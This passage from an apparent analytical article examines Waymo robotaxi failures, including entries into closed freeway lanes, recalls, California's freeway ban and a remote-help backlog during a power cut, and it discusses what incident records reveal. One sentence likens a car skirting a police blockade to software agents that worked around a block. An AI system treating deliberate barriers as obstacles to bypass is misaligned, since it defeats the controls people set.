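| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, after California had barred them |

Waymo said that in the May events the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo didn't name those hazards in its filing, but an obvious candidate is braking sharply in fast traffic, since a stop that is safe on a city street can cause a crash on a freeway. The June update improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

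When a car doesn't recognise a closure, nothing triggers a request for help, so these failures were closer to silent ones than the stops in the power cut were. Part of the June remedy was to let remote staff do more once a car had entered a construction zone. That makes sense for a single car, but it gives more work to the same kind of staff who could not keep up in December.

In the same week as the last three entries, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, briefly using the shoulder. Like the software agents that worked around a block, it treated a deliberate barrier as an obstacle to get around. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's cars from freeways from November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering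 zones where construction workers were present. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Its November recall covered 4,488 cars. At the end of that month, the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

A second recall on the same day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The car apparently needed to remember the officer's instruction while the officer was hidden. Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent must have this kind of memory when the same view can call for different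 actions.

### What incident records add to experiments

None of the experiments described earlier would have revealed the queue for remote help, because they score only one agent or one small team in an altered situation. Each Waymo car in the power cut might have passed such a test, since asking for confirmation at a confusing crossing is sensible and the tester would have answered at once. The problem appeared only when a large fleet met dark signals across the city and sent its requests to a limited staff.

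Unusual conditions can also combine in ways that a tester might not think of. On July 4, a bridge closure, a crowd, poor phone service and low batteries may all have contributed to the same jam. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and obstructed roads. A tester could inject these faults into a simulated fleet.

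A third use is to check whether a fix lasted. Cars entered closed lanes three days after the November 6 update. The same thing seems to have happened with school buses. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 to stop cars from illegally passing buses that had stopped with flashing lights, but Claims Journal reports that most known violations came after the company said the fix was in place. Federal investigators are now examining whether the fix worked. Testing before release can show that an update handles the cases its developers chose, but cars also meet other cases on the road.

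### What the records leave out

Even so, the repeated incidents don't prove that the updates were useless, because an update could have prevented most entries into closed lanes without preventing all of them. Nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars avoided. The 11 incidents in October and early November would be a failure rate of 1 percent if the cars met 1,100 closures, but 0.01 percent if they met 110,000.

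Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is a rare count of successes, but the company didn't say how many cars got stuck. With 70 failures, the cars would have crossed 99 percent of the signals without trouble, and with 700 failures about 91 percent. The retained share can't be calculated without the number of failures. News reports can't supply the share either, because people film robotaxis that block the road rather than those that cross normally.

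A fair comparison would also need human drivers in the same conditions. People drive into floods and past traffic cones too, and the crash studies compare drivers in the same cities but don't match them by weather. A closer comparison is possible. Before Waymo decided on its school-bus recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Someone could do the same for closed lanes by watching a sample and counting how many driverless and human-driven cars enter them.

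Most of the data comes from Waymo, which writes the recall filings and chose what to tell the public about the power cut. Other accounts don't always match Waymo's. The company said the July 4 congestion affected "several" cars, while ABC7 San Francisco reported dozens.

IIHS found similar weaknesses in the federal crash database. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage. They also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, they judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to report. The institute's president, David Harkey, thinks the current system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

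California's new rules require companies to report more data, according to Sierra Daily News. To measure robustness, regulators would need to know more than the number of crashes. They would also need to know how often cars stop in a traffic lane, how long they stay there, how long they wait for remote help, and how many dark traffic signals, floods and road closures they pass without stopping in a lane or waiting for help.
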